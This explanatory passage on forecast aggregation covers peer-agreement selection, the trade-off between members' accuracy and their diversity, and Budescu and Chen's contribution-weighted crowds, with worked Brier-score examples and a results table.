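Wang and colleagues suggest that the method helped little in the hybrid competition because people there made fewer than 40 forecasts each. This doesn't fit all their results, since selection worked well in one Good Judgment Project dataset that also had just under 40 forecasts per person. They also found similar improvements with only 20 events and 30 or 50 people. They warn against using the method if forecasters discuss the questions first or are programs trained on similar data.

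### Rewarding useful disagreement

Selecting people by agreement makes a group's members more accurate but also more alike. For any group that averages its forecasts,

error of the mean = average error of the members − average distance of the members from the mean

where errors and distances are squared. Suppose the members of a crowd have an average Brier score of 0.20 and an average squared distance of 0.04 from their mean. The mean then scores 0.16. If we keep only people close to the crowd, the members' average score might improve to 0.17 while their distance from the mean falls to 0.005. Their mean would then score 0.165, so every typical member is better but the group is slightly worse.

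The last term in the formula is the average quadratic proxy score, measured against the group's own mean. Selecting people with good proxy scores therefore tends to reduce the differences that make averaging useful. Selection helps only if it reduces the members' errors by more than it reduces those differences. In the datasets of Wang and colleagues it usually did, since the top 5% by peer scores had an average Brier score of about 0.15, compared with 0.225 for everyone. Kurvers and colleagues likewise found that groups whose members agreed more had more accurate majorities.

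When outcomes are known, we can reward people for disagreeing with the crowd when it makes the crowd more accurate. Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, define a person's contribution as the crowd's score with her forecasts minus its score without them, averaged over the events she forecast. They drop everyone whose contribution is negative and weight the rest in proportion to their contributions.

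Suppose ten people forecast 60% on average and the event happens. An eleventh person who also says 60% leaves the mean unchanged, so she contributes nothing even though her proxy score is perfect. If she says 90%, the mean rises to 62.7% and its Brier score improves from 0.160 to 0.139, so she helps despite her poor proxy score. If the event had not happened, her 90% would have made the crowd's score worse, so we can't tell whether her disagreement was useful until we know the outcome.

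Budescu and Chen tested the idea on 104 current events, using 420 volunteers who had each forecast at least ten of them. They predicted each event with weights calculated from the others:

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Plain mean of all 420 | 0.163 |
| Weighted by past accuracy | 0.227 |
| Plain mean of the 220 positive contributors | 0.135 |
| Positive contributors, weighted by contribution | 0.117 |

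Most of the improvement came from choosing the right people, and the rest came from weighting them. Weighting people by their past accuracy did worse than not weighting them. One likely reason is that volunteers chose their own questions, so a good record could come from easy events. A person's contribution, by contrast, is measured relative to a crowd that faced the same events. On 90 later events, with weights updated as results came in, contribution weighting improved the score from 0.164 to 0.121.

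A second test used professional forecasts of European inflation and economic growth. For inflation, an unweighted mean of the top six contributors did best, while using fewer than three contributors did worse than using everyone. Budescu and Chen found six by trying every group size on the same data, so a new panel might need a different number. For growth, every method did worse than giving equal probability to each of the seven possible ranges.

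Contributions can't be calculated without outcomes. If we used the other forecasters' mean in place of the outcome, nobody could have a positive contribution, because any difference from that mean would count as harm. The closest substitute is to deliberately preserve some variety, as Jaffe and colleagues did by taking the best program from each group. A hospital could do the same with radiologists who trained in different places.

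The foundation's five forecasters are already a small crowd, and Wang and colleagues' rule would keep them all. Forty questions are too few to rank the good forecasters reliably, so the foundation should drop only those whose agreement with the others is close to chance and give the rest equal weight. Before dropping a forecaster, it should check that she isn't the only one with independent sources.
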